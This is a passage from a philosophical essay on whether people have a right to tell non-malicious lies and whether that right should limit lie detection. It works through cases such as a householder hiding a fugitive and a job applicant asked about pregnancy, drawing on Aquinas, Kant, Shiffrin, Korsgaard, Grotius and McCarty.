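# Is there a right to tell harmless lies, and should lie detection be limited to protect it?

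## What counts as a non-malicious lie, and what a right to lie would be

A non-malicious lie is one that the speaker tells without aiming to exploit or wrong anyone. People tell such lies to spare a friend's feelings, to keep an illness private, or to hide someone from a mob. Theologians and philosophers have argued at least since Augustine about whether these lies are ever permissible. A lie detector that worked would expose them as well as fraudulent lies. Some writers conclude that law or custom should limit the use of detectors so that people can still tell lies that wrong nobody. Others deny that there is any right to lie, and still others accept the right but think it doesn't protect the liar from being found out.

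Four cases cover most of the ground:

- After a concert that went badly, the pianist asks a friend how she played. He thinks she played poorly and tells her it was lovely.
- An employer asks a job applicant whether she is pregnant. She is, and she says no.
- Armed men are hunting a man because of his religion. They ask a householder whether he is inside. He is in the attic, and the householder says the house is empty.
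- A man selling his car knows that the brakes are failing. He tells the buyer they are sound.

The seller's lie is malicious because it gets him the buyer's money and puts her in danger. The other three lies seem different, but explaining how takes some work, and explaining what that means for lie detection takes more work.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. A lie doesn't have to be believed, or even be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set during the Spanish Civil War, guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he says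 "the cemetery". Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta still lied, because he believed his statement was false and intended the guards to believe it.

Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this definition. Some hold that lying requires no intention to deceive. On their view, a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant is lying even if he doesn't hope anyone will believe him. Brower, in *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*, attributes this position to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Other philosophers define lying more narrowly, so that a statement is a lie only if it violates a right of the listener. Ali, in *Why Shouldn't I Lie?*, traces a view of this kind to Hugo Grotius and Benjamin Constant, who held that an untruth is not a lie when the listener has no right to the truth. Ali prefers to settle whether someone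 lied before asking whether the lie was justified.

Ali's order is clearly better for questions about detection. On the narrow definition, the householder isn't lying to the armed men, so we can't ask whether he has a right to lie to them. Yet a lie detector would react to him as it would to any other liar. So a lie here means a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it, whether or not the listener deserves the truth.

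People can deceive without lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks," which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. People can also deceive with accurate statistics. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) gives the example of telling women that breast screening cuts their risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, when the same data amount to one death fewer per thousand women. Deception doesn't require words either, as in Ali's example of leaving packed bags by the front door so that a passer-by will think the owner is going away.

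Silence is not a lie either, except where convention turns it into a statement. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand when the court questioned the panel. The court took that as a "no", and he was guilty of perjury. Some spoken untruths also fall outside the definition. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may expect him to understand that she does not want to see him. The friend at the concert, by contrast, wants the pianist to believe that she played well, so he is lying. His is a white lie, a minor lie told out of kindness or politeness.

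These distinctions matter because people who tell non-malicious lies usually have an alternative. The friend could say "What a piece to take on!" and the applicant could decline to answer, though whether such substitutes work is a large question. The distinctions also affect what a lie detector would find. Mary believes every word she says, so a device that compared her beliefs with her statements would find no mismatch, but one that detected nervousness might still react to her.

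### Sorting lies by what they are for

The oldest classification still in use sorts lies by the liar's purpose. In the question on *Lying* in his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas distinguishes useful lies, which aim to help someone or remove some evil, from humorous lies, which aim to give pleasure, and pernicious lies, which aim to do harm. He thought all of them sinful, but he considered the sin smaller when the liar intended a better good.

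Aquinas fits Augustine's list of eight kinds of lie into this scheme, and three of the four cases fit that list fairly easily. The householder's lie harms no one and saves a man from death. The friend's lie resembles the kind told from an excessive desire to please, which Aquinas counts as humorous and therefore ranks as worse than a lie to save a life. The seller's lie is pernicious because it benefits one person by hurting another.

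The applicant is harder to place. Augustine's list does include a lie that hurts no one and helps someone hold on to his money, but Aquinas describes the lies of that group as seeking an advantage for *someone else*. The applicant is protecting herself. A more recent scheme has a little more room for her. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, separates altruistic lies, which people tell to benefit others, from selfish ones, and adds that selfish lies in self-defence may be easier to accept than the rest. It makes sense to treat these self-protective lies as a class of their own: lies that shield the speaker from harm or intrusion and do not take something from others. Non-malicious lies are then mainly of two kinds, altruistic and self-protective. (Jokes mostly drop out, since the joker does not expect anyone to believe them.)

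"Non-malicious" describes the liar's aim, and a lie with a good aim can still do harm. Stokke calls an altruistic lie "balanced" when the liar accepts that it will hurt someone to some extent. He also discusses paternalistic lies, which aim to benefit the person who hears them. For example, the police might tell a widow that her husband died instantly in the crash, when they know that his death was slow and painful. They mean well, but they give her a false belief about her own life without asking her, and Stokke thinks it is reasonable to call that an interference with her autonomy. So people who speak of a right to tell "harmless" lies are usually claiming a right that also covers some lies that do harm.

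Self-protective lies that hide a wrong are the hardest to classify. Suppose a married man is having an affair and denies it when his wife asks. He is protecting himself, since he might lose his home and his children's respect if he told the truth. But she may be deciding whether to stay with him or have another child, and his denial partly takes that decision away from her. Ali, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Kupfer, describes this restriction of the deceived person's freedom as a harm inherent in deception. On those grounds, the husband's lie looks more like the seller's than the applicant's.

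Suppose a newspaper reporter asks the same question, and the man gives the same answer to hide the same affair. The reporter loses a story. Ali uses Bill Clinton's denial of "sexual relations" with Monica Lewinsky to make a similar point, suggesting that many of the people who wanted an answer had no right to one. (Ali also offers the generous interpretation that Clinton arguably did not lie, because he may have privately understood the phrase in a way that made his denial true.) Others would answer that a president's conduct with a junior employee is public business.

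So how a lie is classified can depend on who is asking and what they are owed, as well as on what the liar is hiding. Even in the applicant's case, an employer might complain that her lie took away his chance to hire someone who would be at work all year. Calling her lie self-protective assumes that he was not entitled to choose on that basis. That assumption seems right to many people, but it is a moral judgement about employers, and knowing the applicant's state of mind would not settle it.

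### Three things a "right to lie" could mean

The word "right" covers several different relations, and much of the confusion about lying and detection comes from failing to distinguish them. The standard way to do so comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), a person has a *privilege*, or liberty, to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. She has a *claim* that someone else act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way if and only if that person has a duty to her to do so.

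A right to lie could therefore be any of these:

- a liberty to lie, which means that the speaker has no duty to refrain from the lie;
- a claim against punishment, which means that others have a duty not to penalise the speaker for it;
- a claim against detection, which means that others have a duty not to use certain means to find out that the speaker is lying.

None of them entails the others. A child playing hide-and-seek is at liberty to hide behind a curtain, but has no claim against being found, because the seeker breaks no rule by pulling the curtain back. Similarly, in the state of nature that Thomas Hobbes imagined, everyone is at liberty to defend himself and nobody has a claim against attack.

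In hide-and-seek, the hider does have one claim against the seeker, who must not peek while counting. This claim restricts one means of detection, but it comes from a separate rule, which the players have because the game would be dull without it. It doesn't follow from the liberty to hide. If liars have a claim against lie detectors, it too must come from something other than the liberty to lie.

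Conversely, people can have a moral right to do something morally wrong, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981. Brownlee (2020) follows him in *Getting Rights out of Wrongs*, giving as examples the rights to say mean things, to be wasteful, and to join xenophobic groups. These acts are morally impermissible, but the person has a claim that others not interfere. Someone could therefore agree with Aquinas that the friend at the concert did wrong by lying, and still hold that nobody may punish him for it.

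Herstein (2012), in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, bases the right to do wrong on autonomy, arguing that people need some protected room to choose badly if they are to live their own lives and form their own moral characters. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, replies that permissible options already leave enough room, because some permissible acts are morally better than others. This reply has some force for lying, since a person who can choose between blunt honesty, tact and silence has plenty of chances to form a character without a protected option of lying. Herstein also concedes that some objections limit how often the appeal to autonomy applies and how much it weighs. So Waldron's point shows that a right to tell wrongful lies is coherent, but not that it exists.

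It is also unclear whether detection counts as interference. The friend can still say that the concert was lovely, even if a detector stops the pianist from believing him. If he has only a right to speak without hindrance, she can use the detector and still fully respect that right. He would need a stronger claim, one against her using certain means to find out that he is lying, and rights to do wrong do not obviously extend that far.

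### What lie detectors register

An ideal lie detector would register a gap between what a person believes and what they say. Actual methods look for signs of that gap. Vicianova (2015), in *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection*, traces them to China around 1000 BC, where suspects had to fill their mouths with dry rice and spit it out. Rice that was still dry counted as proof of lying, on the theory that fear dries the mouth. The polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and the electrical response of the skin, none of which, Vicianova notes, is specific to deception. Other methods code small facial movements, measure a voice tremor that is supposed to shift under stress, record brain activity with scanners and electrodes, or assess a speaker's behaviour or choice of words.

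Even a perfectly accurate detector would show only that the speaker disbelieves the statement. It would have caught Ibbieta, although his statement was true. It would give the same reading for the friend who praises the concert and the seller who praises the brakes, because it doesn't detect the purpose of a lie. Someone would have to work out the purpose afterwards, when the pianist would already know that the friend's praise was insincere.

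### The argument for restricting detection

With these pieces in place, the argument that a right to tell non-malicious lies should limit lie detection runs roughly as follows:

1. Some lies are non-malicious, and people may permissibly tell them.
2. These lies protect things worth protecting, such as feelings, private matters and sometimes lives.
3. Lie detection, if it worked and people could use it freely, would expose these lies or frighten people out of telling them.
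4. **If a person may permissibly tell a lie, others have a duty not to detect it.**
5. No narrower remedy would do: silence cannot take the place of the lie, and detectors cannot pick out the malicious lies and leave the others alone.
6. The malicious lies that a restriction would leave undiscovered do less harm than the restriction prevents.
7. Therefore law or custom should restrict lie detection.

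All the premises are open to dispute, but premise 4 needs the most support. It infers a claim ("others may not detect this lie") from a liberty ("this lie is permissible"), and the hide-and-seek example shows that this inference is invalid without a further reason. Counterexamples are also easy to find. A man planning a surprise party tells his wife that they are going out for a quiet dinner. His lie is permissible if any lie is, yet she wrongs nobody when she can tell from his face that he is lying.

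One way out is to drop premise 4 and argue only that a restriction would do more good than harm. That is a respectable argument, but it no longer rests on anyone's right to lie, and it depends on the comparison in premise 6. The other way is to find the missing reason, which is much easier in some cases than in others. The armed men have a duty not to hunt the fugitive, so they may not find him with a lie detector, with dogs, or by searching the attic. They owe that duty to the fugitive, and it would hold even if Aquinas were right that the householder should not have lied. If the employer has no business knowing whether the applicant is pregnant, he may not scan her brain to find out, just as he may not read her medical file. Here too, the reason is her claim to keep the fact private, and her liberty to lie about it adds little.

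The friend at the concert has no such claim. He is hiding his opinion of the pianist's playing, and she asked him for it. He can hardly complain if she studies his face while he answers, as people do. Anyone who wants to restrict lie detection in this case has to explain what changes when she uses a machine instead.

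## The view that no one has a right to lie

The argument for restricting lie detection assumes that some lies are permissible. A long tradition in theology and philosophy holds that nobody has a liberty to lie, whatever the lie is for. On this view, the friend at the concert, the job applicant and even the householder with a man in his attic have a duty not to assert what they believe is false.

Most people find this hard to accept in the householder's case, which defenders of the view have been working on for some sixteen centuries. *Is Lying Ever Right?* (Mirus, 2020) retells Augustine's version from *De Mendacio*, the first extensive treatise on lying. Firmus, the bishop of Thagaste, was hiding a man from imperial officers. Rather than lie, he told them that he would not say where the man was. He kept refusing under torture until they brought him before the emperor, who admired his virtue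 and pardoned the fugitive. Augustine took this as evidence that God can rescue people who hold fast to the truth. Readers without that faith will notice that the fugitive's life depended on the emperor's decision. Still, the story shows that the prohibition covers false assertion but not withholding the truth.

### The purpose of speech

Augustine and Aquinas both argued that people have speech so that they can make their thoughts known to one another, and that someone who asserts what he disbelieves uses speech against that purpose. On their view, it is wrong to use a natural power against its purpose, so every lie is wrong. Aquinas added that words are naturally signs of what is in the speaker's mind, and a liar uses them to signify something that isn't there. This reasoning doesn't depend on the lie's consequences or the liar's motive, so the prohibition has no exceptions.

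Besong (2023), in *Are “White Lies” Ever Permissible?*, sets out the general principle behind the argument. In the natural-law tradition, people flourish by using their natural powers for those powers' inbuilt ends, and they always do wrong when they use a power contrary to its end. He adds that even one good act that did this would disprove the principle. So a natural-law theorist cannot treat the householder as a rare exception. But anyone who is surer that the householder did right than that natural powers have binding purposes will give up the principle.

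The principle looks like the weakest step. A wine taster who spits out the wine uses her mouth without nourishing herself, and nobody thinks she does wrong. Defenders can reply that she uses her mouth for something other than its purpose, whereas a liar uses speech against its purpose. Even if that distinction holds, it is unclear why acting against a faculty's purpose should be morally wrong and not just odd.

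Christopher Tollefsen's *Lying and Christian Ethics* (2014) defends the prohibition on grounds that more people can accept. Tollefsen argues that a lie damages the speaker's integrity by setting his outward self against his inward self, and that it also damages his community with the listener. People care about integrity whatever they think about natural purposes. But the householder is a difficult case for this argument too. His lie expresses his decision to protect the fugitive, so it isn't obvious that he would have more integrity if he told the truth.

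The tradition has always allowed concealment. Aquinas held that one may not lie to rescue another person from danger, but may prudently withhold the truth. Later Catholic theologians tried to extend this permission with the doctrine of mental reservation, under which a speaker silently adds words that make his statement true. Mirus gives the example of a boy who has broken a neighbour's window with a baseball and says he didn't break it, while thinking "with my bat". This form of the doctrine permits nearly every lie, and the Vatican understandably condemned it in 1679.

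### Kant's reply to Constant

The most famous defence of the prohibition, Immanuel Kant's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), does not rely on natural purposes. Kant was replying to the writer Benjamin Constant, who had accused "a German philosopher" that year of holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend had taken refuge in our house. According to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, Kant had not defended such an absolute duty in his earlier publications.

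Kant first narrows the case to a man who cannot avoid answering yes or no. He does not object to silence, but as Timmermann explains, the assailant in these stories will kill the householder too if he gets no answer. Kant then asks whether this man has a right to be untruthful, and whether he might even be *bound* to be untruthful to prevent the crime, and answers no to both.

Constant had argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Kant replies that a "right to the truth" is a meaningless expression, because nobody's will determines whether a statement is true. A speaker does control his truthfulness, meaning whether he says what he believes, and Kant thinks we owe everyone truthfulness in statements we can't avoid making. The murderer has no complaint if the householder lies to him, since he had no right to force an answer. But the liar does what he can to destroy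 trust in declarations generally. Contracts depend on that trust, so every right that rests on a contract would lose its force. The lie therefore wrongs mankind, even when it wrongs no individual. Kant calls this a formal wrong and thinks it is worse than an injustice to one person, because the liar adopts a principle that undermines justice generally.

Kant's argument concerns what would follow if people had a *right* to lie for good motives, so it doesn't depend on the implausible claim that a lie to a murderer weakens anyone's contracts. The argument has some force against a broad permission, since a debtor could always say that he had lied about repaying for his children's sake. It has much less force against a narrow one, because people would go on trusting contracts even if everyone knew that householders lie to armed killers. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and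 traces it to the theologian Johann David Michaelis, who had presented it at Göttingen in 1750.

Kant's most notorious claim is that a liar can be held responsible for a death he was trying to prevent. Suppose the householder tells the murderer that his friend is not at home. Unknown to the householder, the friend has gone out, and the murderer meets and kills him after leaving the house. Kant says that a court could justly hold the householder responsible for the death, because if he had told the truth as he knew it, the murderer might have searched the house and the neighbours might have caught him there. If the householder answers truthfully and his friend dies, the law can find no fault with him, because he had a duty to be truthful and the death was an accident as far as he was concerned.

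*The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard, 1986) explains why Kant treats the two outcomes so differently. A truthful speaker leaves the other person to decide what to do, and responsibility passes to that person. A liar tries to control what happens by controlling what the other person believes, so he is responsible for the result, good or bad. This is a decent reason to hold liars answerable for more than truth-tellers, but it doesn't show that a truth-teller who knows why the murderer wants the information is answerable for nothing. Korsgaard finds it grotesque for him to say merely that he has done his part.

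### Reading the essay as legal philosophy

Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, argues that readers have misunderstood Kant's essay by treating it as advice about personal virtue. Kant keeps returning to what a public court should do and doesn't use the main tools of his ethics, such as the test of whether everyone could act on the same principle.

Varden reads the essay alongside Kant's main work on law, the *Doctrine of Right*, where Kant says that people are free to tell others things, sincerely or not, because the listeners can decide whether to believe them. Words alone usually take nothing from anyone. Varden finds two kinds of exception. Defamation takes away a person's good name, and a lie in a contractual negotiation obtains something the other party wouldn't otherwise have agreed to give. So the man who lies about his car's brakes wrongs the buyer. The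 householder doesn't wrong the murderer by lying, but the murderer wrongs the householder by using threats to get information he has no right to obtain.

Varden explains why the householder might have to answer for his friend's death if he lies by comparing him to someone who gives a stranger false directions, which lead the stranger into a dangerous neighbourhood where a robber attacks him. The liar is partly responsible for what happens because he gave the stranger a false picture of his situation. Telling the truth is a way to stay out of the affair, and on Varden's reading Kant wants the law to keep that option open. If the law required householders to lie, anyone who ran into a stranger's home could legally oblige that stranger to deceive a dangerous man.

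This reading also changes the case of a Nazi officer looking for Jews. Varden argues that the law may punish lying as a general wrong, apart from any harm that follows, only when someone lies to or on behalf of a public authority. The Nazi regime denied whole groups of people their rights, so it was never a public authority in Kant's sense. It was closer to what he called barbarism, meaning power without freedom or law, so nobody had a duty to be truthful to its officers.

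On Varden's account, Kant denies that people have a liberty to lie but gives most liars something close to a claim against punishment, so long as their lies cause no harm. This makes the essay much less monstrous, but some difficulties remain. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, objects that Kant fails to address the fact that the murderer is attacking the conditions of lawful life. Timmermann also reads the essay as philosophy of law, but he points out that by the 1790s Kant also held that people have an absolute ethical duty to themselves to be truthful. So Kant would still think that a householder who lied had acted wrongly, even if no court could punish him.

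### Lies and the trust that speech needs

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin agrees with Kant that a lie does more than wrong the person who hears it, but she replaces his point about contracts with a much broader one. People can't look into each other's minds. Her book *Speech Matters* (2014), in a passage quoted in *Can We Express Our Minds?* (2025), describes speech and expression as "the only precise avenues" by which others can know a person as the individual she is. People need that knowledge to cooperate, to develop as thinkers, and to end conflicts without violence, so they need good reason to trust what others tell them.

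On this account, a lie can be wrong even if it does no measurable damage. Shiffrin's argument in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019) concerns which motives people could openly act on while preserving the conditions for moral relationships, and she says it makes no prediction about consequences. If everyone knew that speakers felt free to assert what they disbelieve whenever it served their purposes, listeners would have no rational basis for treating an assertion as evidence of what the speaker thinks. A liar acts on that motive whether or not anyone finds out.

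This argument works better than Kant's against kind lies. If the pianist knows that her friend would say "lovely" after any performance, she learns nothing when he says it after a good one. She loses something when he lies, even if the lie makes her happy, because she might otherwise have relied on his praise.

Shiffrin does allow false statements in what she calls justified suspended contexts, where a good reason that anyone could recognise suspends the usual presumption that speakers mean what they say. Examples include theatre, jokes and some polite exchanges. She mentions guests and people who have just shared their work, who may feel vulnerable and need welcome before information. The friend's remark straight after the concert was probably made in such a context. But if the pianist sits down with him the next day and asks whether she should give up her job to play full time, he owes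 her a sincere answer.

Shiffrin's treatment of the murderer is similar but narrower. The householder may speak falsely about where the victim is because he could not ethically give that information, since doing so would make him complicit in the crime. Shiffrin does not think it is enough that the murderer has no right to the information. According to Simpson's review of *Speech Matters*, the householder may not volunteer an elaborate fiction, or pretend to help the murderer while working against him. Shiffrin is especially opposed to deceiving a wrongdoer about how he might make amends, because he may one day rejoin the moral community and will then need to be able to trust people.

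The job applicant seems to get no such exemption and would have to decline to answer. She wouldn't be complicit in a crime if she said she was pregnant, and Shiffrin counts job applications and testimony under oath among the settings where truthfulness matters more than usual. Shiffrin would have the law tolerate some falsehoods people tell about themselves, but not on job applications, and only where the speaker neither intends to deceive anyone nor does so.

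Simpson thinks that Shiffrin overstates the damage a lie does. Shiffrin believes that people can rebuild relations with someone who has used violence against them. Simpson argues that if so, they can surely rebuild relations with someone who has tricked them, even if the trickery makes it harder. This serious objection leaves Shiffrin's reasons against lying in place but suggests that other reasons can outweigh them in an emergency, which would make her prohibition a strong presumption against lying.

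### Making room for the murderer

Korsgaard tries to keep the prohibition as an ideal while letting the householder lie. She relies on the claim that two versions of Kant's basic moral principle, the categorical imperative, give different answers in this case.

The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that one could not will everyone to follow. On Korsgaard's reading, the test is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in those circumstances did it. Most lies fail this test because they work only as long as most people are truthful. But if the murderer hides his intentions and asks his question like an ordinary caller, he will assume that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. He would then believe the answer even if everyone lied to murderers and murderers knew it. The lie would still work, so the formula doesn't forbid it.

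The Formula of Humanity forbids treating people merely as means. To apply it, Korsgaard asks whether the other person *could* assent to what one is doing. Suppose a man asks to borrow money and falsely promises to repay it. If the lender knows the promise is false and hands over the money anyway, she is giving him a gift, not accepting a false promise. People can't assent to a deception while it is happening, because a person who knows about it is no longer deceived. On this test, all lies are wrong.

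Korsgaard combines the two formulas using the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for dealing with injustice. The Formula of Humanity governs ordinary life. When following it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the Formula of Universal Law limits what the person may do in the meantime. So the householder may lie, and Korsgaard thinks a good person would, both to help the victim and out of self-respect, since the murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty for his own ends.

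Timmermann doubts that permission to lie should depend on the murderer's deceit. In the traditional story the murderer arrives openly with a drawn sword, and it would be strange if his frankness earned him the truth. Korsgaard answers that the householder should refuse to speak to an openly murderous caller, and may lie if the caller extorts a reply by force. She has more trouble with her own example of a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey so that he can find people who meet his criteria for a gift. Someone who has guessed his plan lies to get the money. This lie also passes the universal-law test, which is an uncomfortable result for a theory meant to deal with evil. Korsgaard concedes that she can't show the lie to be impermissible, although she sees no good reason to tell it. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the universal-law formula rules out lying too. If that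 is correct, even the more permissive level of her theory doesn't permit such lies.

Japa Pallikkathayil's *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010) rejects the test of possible assent. She argues that what counts as using someone merely as a means depends on what people are entitled to, and that political philosophy and even political decisions have to settle much of this. On an account of this kind, the fact that someone couldn't agree to a deception doesn't show that it wrongs him. One has to ask whether it interferes with something that was his to decide. The murderer was never entitled to decide whether to kill the man in the attic, so the householder could mislead the murderer without treating him merely as a means.

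The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte made no such allowances. As Nisenbaum explains, he argued in 1798 that people who see lying as the only way out are really afraid for their own lives. The householder could tell the man with the sword that he owes him no answer, urge him to abandon his plan, and warn him that he will otherwise take the victim's side. Firmus did roughly this. This response avoids both lying and handing the victim over, but it may get the householder killed, and if the murderer then searches the attic, the victim dies as well. Korsgaard and Shiffrin both allow a false answer at that point. The householder is the hardest case for the prohibition, and its most careful modern defenders have mostly made an exception for him.

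### What the prohibition implies for lie detection

If nobody has a right to lie, then exposing a lie takes nothing from the liar that he was entitled to. A woman who discovers that her friend lied about enjoying a concert hasn't violated any right of his. On this view, the argument for restricting lie detection fails because it assumes a right to lie, and it fails for white lies as much as for fraud. This is the simplest argument against restricting detection, and it is sufficient for a reader who accepts that nobody may lie.

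But the same philosophers insist that people may keep quiet. The prohibition on lying would be unbearable if people had no honest way to keep things to themselves. Aquinas permits prudent concealment. On Varden's reading, Kant holds that others have no right to a person's information, and that it is up to her what to share. Shiffrin writes that "the free thinker must have privacy and control over what to reveal." Fichte allows less silence, since he thinks we have a duty to tell others any truth that bears on what they are doing, though he too would refuse the murderer. Silence may not keep a secret, however. Korsgaard notes that refusing to answer usually arouses suspicion, because people normally do answer.

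Some uses of a lie detector would take away the option of staying silent to keep a secret, because a person's breathing and blood pressure can change even when he says nothing. Suppose the armed men strap the householder to a polygraph and read out the rooms of his house, and the trace jumps at "attic". If the machine were reliable, he would have revealed where the fugitive was without saying a word. Firmus, who held out under torture, could not have kept his secret from such a device. So even someone who thinks lying is always wrong has a reason to object to these uses that doesn't depend on protecting lies.

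The objection doesn't apply to every use of a detector. The car seller chose to describe his brakes to get the buyer's money, and she is entitled to know whether they work. If she checks his statement for signs of deceit, she learns nothing that he had a right to withhold. But the friend at the concert could fairly complain if the pianist hooked him up to a machine after he had declined to give an opinion.

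The case of the job applicant is harder. If she refuses to answer and the employer scans her brain anyway, he overrides a silence that everyone in this tradition allows her. Suppose instead that she lies and says she isn't pregnant, and he scans her to check. If he had no business knowing about the pregnancy before she lied, her lie doesn't seem to change that, though a strict opponent of lying might say that she gave up her protection by lying. Even if all lying is wrong, a woman who lies to a nosy neighbour about what is in her diary hasn't given him permission to read it.

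## The view that we may lie to people with no claim to the truth

A nosy neighbour has no claim to know what is in someone's diary. Strict opponents of lying say that the diary's owner may refuse to tell him but may not lie to him. A rival tradition says she may do either, because a lie wrongs only a listener who is entitled to the truth. On this view, the householder does not wrong the armed men by saying the house is empty, but the car seller wrongs the buyer by lying about the brakes, because he owes her an honest answer. Much therefore depends on who is entitled to which truths, and defenders of the view have disagreed about that from the start.

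### From war to prying

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave the view its classic form in 1625, in *On the Law of War and Peace*, while asking which tricks an army may use against its enemy. In the chapter *What is Lawful in War*, he says that a lie in the common sense is a deliberate statement contrary to what the speaker thinks, while a lie in the strict sense must also violate an existing right of the person addressed. This right is the freedom to judge for oneself. Grotius thinks people tacitly agreed to respect it when they began to use language, since words would otherwise have been useless.

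Grotius lists cases in which people lack this right or have given it up. Children and the insane lack the power of judgement that a lie would injure. Someone who overhears a remark meant for another person has no complaint if it misleads him. A listener who would be glad of the deception if he discovered it has in effect consented, as when Arria consoled Paetus with a fiction after his son's death. People in authority may sometimes deceive those under them. A falsehood is also allowable when nothing else will save an innocent life or secure something equally important, though a 1925 translation has only "perhaps permissible". These exceptions don't cover promises or oaths, even between enemies, because a promise gives the other side a new right to have it kept.

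This list permits what the householder needs to do, but it permits the job applicant less. Grotius suggests answering an "urgent and impertinent question" ambiguously, which he doesn't count as lying if the speaker means one of the answer's ordinary senses.

Benjamin Constant, now known mostly as Kant's opponent, wanted to save the duty of truthfulness. He thought society would collapse if people either applied that duty without exception or abandoned it. When a sound principle seems unworkable, he argued, we are missing an intermediate principle for applying it. He found one by analysing duty. One person's duty, he held, corresponds to another's right, so we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

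Taken literally, the last clause would permit far too many lies. The truth about the brakes harms the seller by losing him the sale. Constant must have meant something like *wrongful* harm, but then we need to know what the buyer is entitled to before we can apply his principle. Kant also rejected the first half of the argument, because he thought a lie could wrong mankind without wronging the listener.

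The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued that we may lie to people who pry, not only to murderers. He thought lies were wrong because a liar compels people by giving them false reasons to act, much as a robber compels them by force. Anyone entitled to resist by force may therefore resist by lying. Schopenhauer applied this to unjustified questions about a person's private or business affairs. An honest answer would put her in the questioner's power, and "I can't tell you" would show him where the secret was. Schopenhauer compared such a lie to spikes on a garden wall. For example, a traveller carrying a large sum of money will certainly lie to a stranger who asks why he went to the place he has come from.

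The traveller is a good example because the stranger may well be a robber. The wall is a worse example because an honest visitor can see the spikes and use the gate, whereas a lie deceives harmless questioners as well as dangerous ones. Schopenhauer answered that we have to assume other people may bear us ill will, and he accepted that a prying questioner might come to harm by relying on the lie. He insisted that lying is wrong except in self-defence, but a person who suspects everyone will think many lies meet that condition.

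### Questions that silence would answer

The American philosopher Richard McCarty develops Schopenhauer's point about "I can't tell you". He defines a *trap question* as one that a person can't evade without conveying the true answer. If a murderer asks whether Julia is in the house and the householder says he would rather not answer, the murderer knows she is there.

McCarty uses Kant's own methods to defend lying in reply to trap questions. He first imagines everyone acting on the principle "I'll ask trap questions in order to learn others' secrets". People would then routinely give evasive answers, whether or not they had anything to hide, and evasion would stop revealing anything. The principle defeats itself, so acting on it is wrong. He then turns to Kant's theory of rights, in which having a right includes being authorised to coerce anyone who hinders it. A trap question interferes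 with a person's freedom to keep information to herself, and she may resist that interference just as a landowner may push a trespasser off her land. Evasion would fail, so she may lie. McCarty adds that "right to lie" is a slightly misleading name, because the right is to say whatever she wishes, true or false.

On this view, the right to lie has limits. A man who has stolen a necklace may not lie when its owner asks whether he took it, because he was never free to conceal the theft. Police and courts may ask trap questions in the course of restoring justice. A lie must also go no further than it needs to, so the householder may say that Julia isn't there but shouldn't send the murderer to a neighbour.

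One of McCarty's examples stretches the argument. A detective investigating a shooting learns that the dead man had been having an affair that turns out to be irrelevant to the case. After the case closes, the widow asks him whether her husband was unfaithful. McCarty thinks the detective may reply, "Nothing like that turned up." But the widow isn't setting a trap. She is asking about her own marriage and may not know there is anything to hide. In the argument from Kant, the wrongdoers are people who set out to extract secrets, a much smaller group than people whose questions are awkward to dodge. Even when a question is a trap, that shows only that silence won't keep the secret, not whether the questioner is entitled to it.

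The philosopher Steffen Borge argues that to ask a question properly, the questioner must believe it is warranted, and that it is warranted only if his relation to the other person lets him demand or expect a sincere answer. A doctor may ask a patient how much she drinks, but a stranger on a bus may not. Borge says evasion gives people away because listeners assume that a speaker is rational and attribute to her whatever belief would explain her failure to cooperate. He calls this kind of unintended admission a *conversational admitture*. He also proposes a principle of privacy, under which people have a presumptive right to guard some of their thoughts, feelings and personal history. He concludes that a person may have a right to lie when someone uses an unwarranted question to force such an admission.

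Laurence Thomas focuses more on the question than on the questioner. In *Being Moral and Handling the Truth* (2014), he allows lies that save nobody's life, but only in reply to an "egregious morally infelicitous question". He contrasts parents telling a child that they adopted her, which affirms her, with parents telling a child that they once considered aborting her, which doesn't. In another of his examples, a man admits to a friend that he has felt some attraction to the friend's spouse. We normally owe sincerity to a child or a close friend, so Borge's test would have trouble excusing a lie to either. Thomas also argues that a society would be unstable if people had an unfailing duty to tell the truth, because anyone could then obtain it merely by asking a morally infelicitous question.

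### Privacy, sex and perjury

After the Clinton–Lewinsky affair, the legal philosopher Anita Allen wrote the fullest defence of lies about private life. In *Lying to Protect Privacy*, Allen (1999) starts from the good of privacy, which she regards as a moral entitlement akin to freedom and equality, and says little about the evil of snooping. Sexual privacy, for instance, lets people discover and express what they want without justifying it to others who might find it ridiculous or disgusting. Lies sometimes protect that privacy, as when a lesbian says she isn't one to avoid rejection or a beating.

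In Allen's account, Oscar Wilde denied being a sodomite partly because the word stood for filth and depravity and had nothing to do with his relationships as he understood them. But he went too far when he sued the Marquess of Queensberry for libel, a case he could pursue only by telling lies that were easy to disprove, and he served two years' hard labour as a result.

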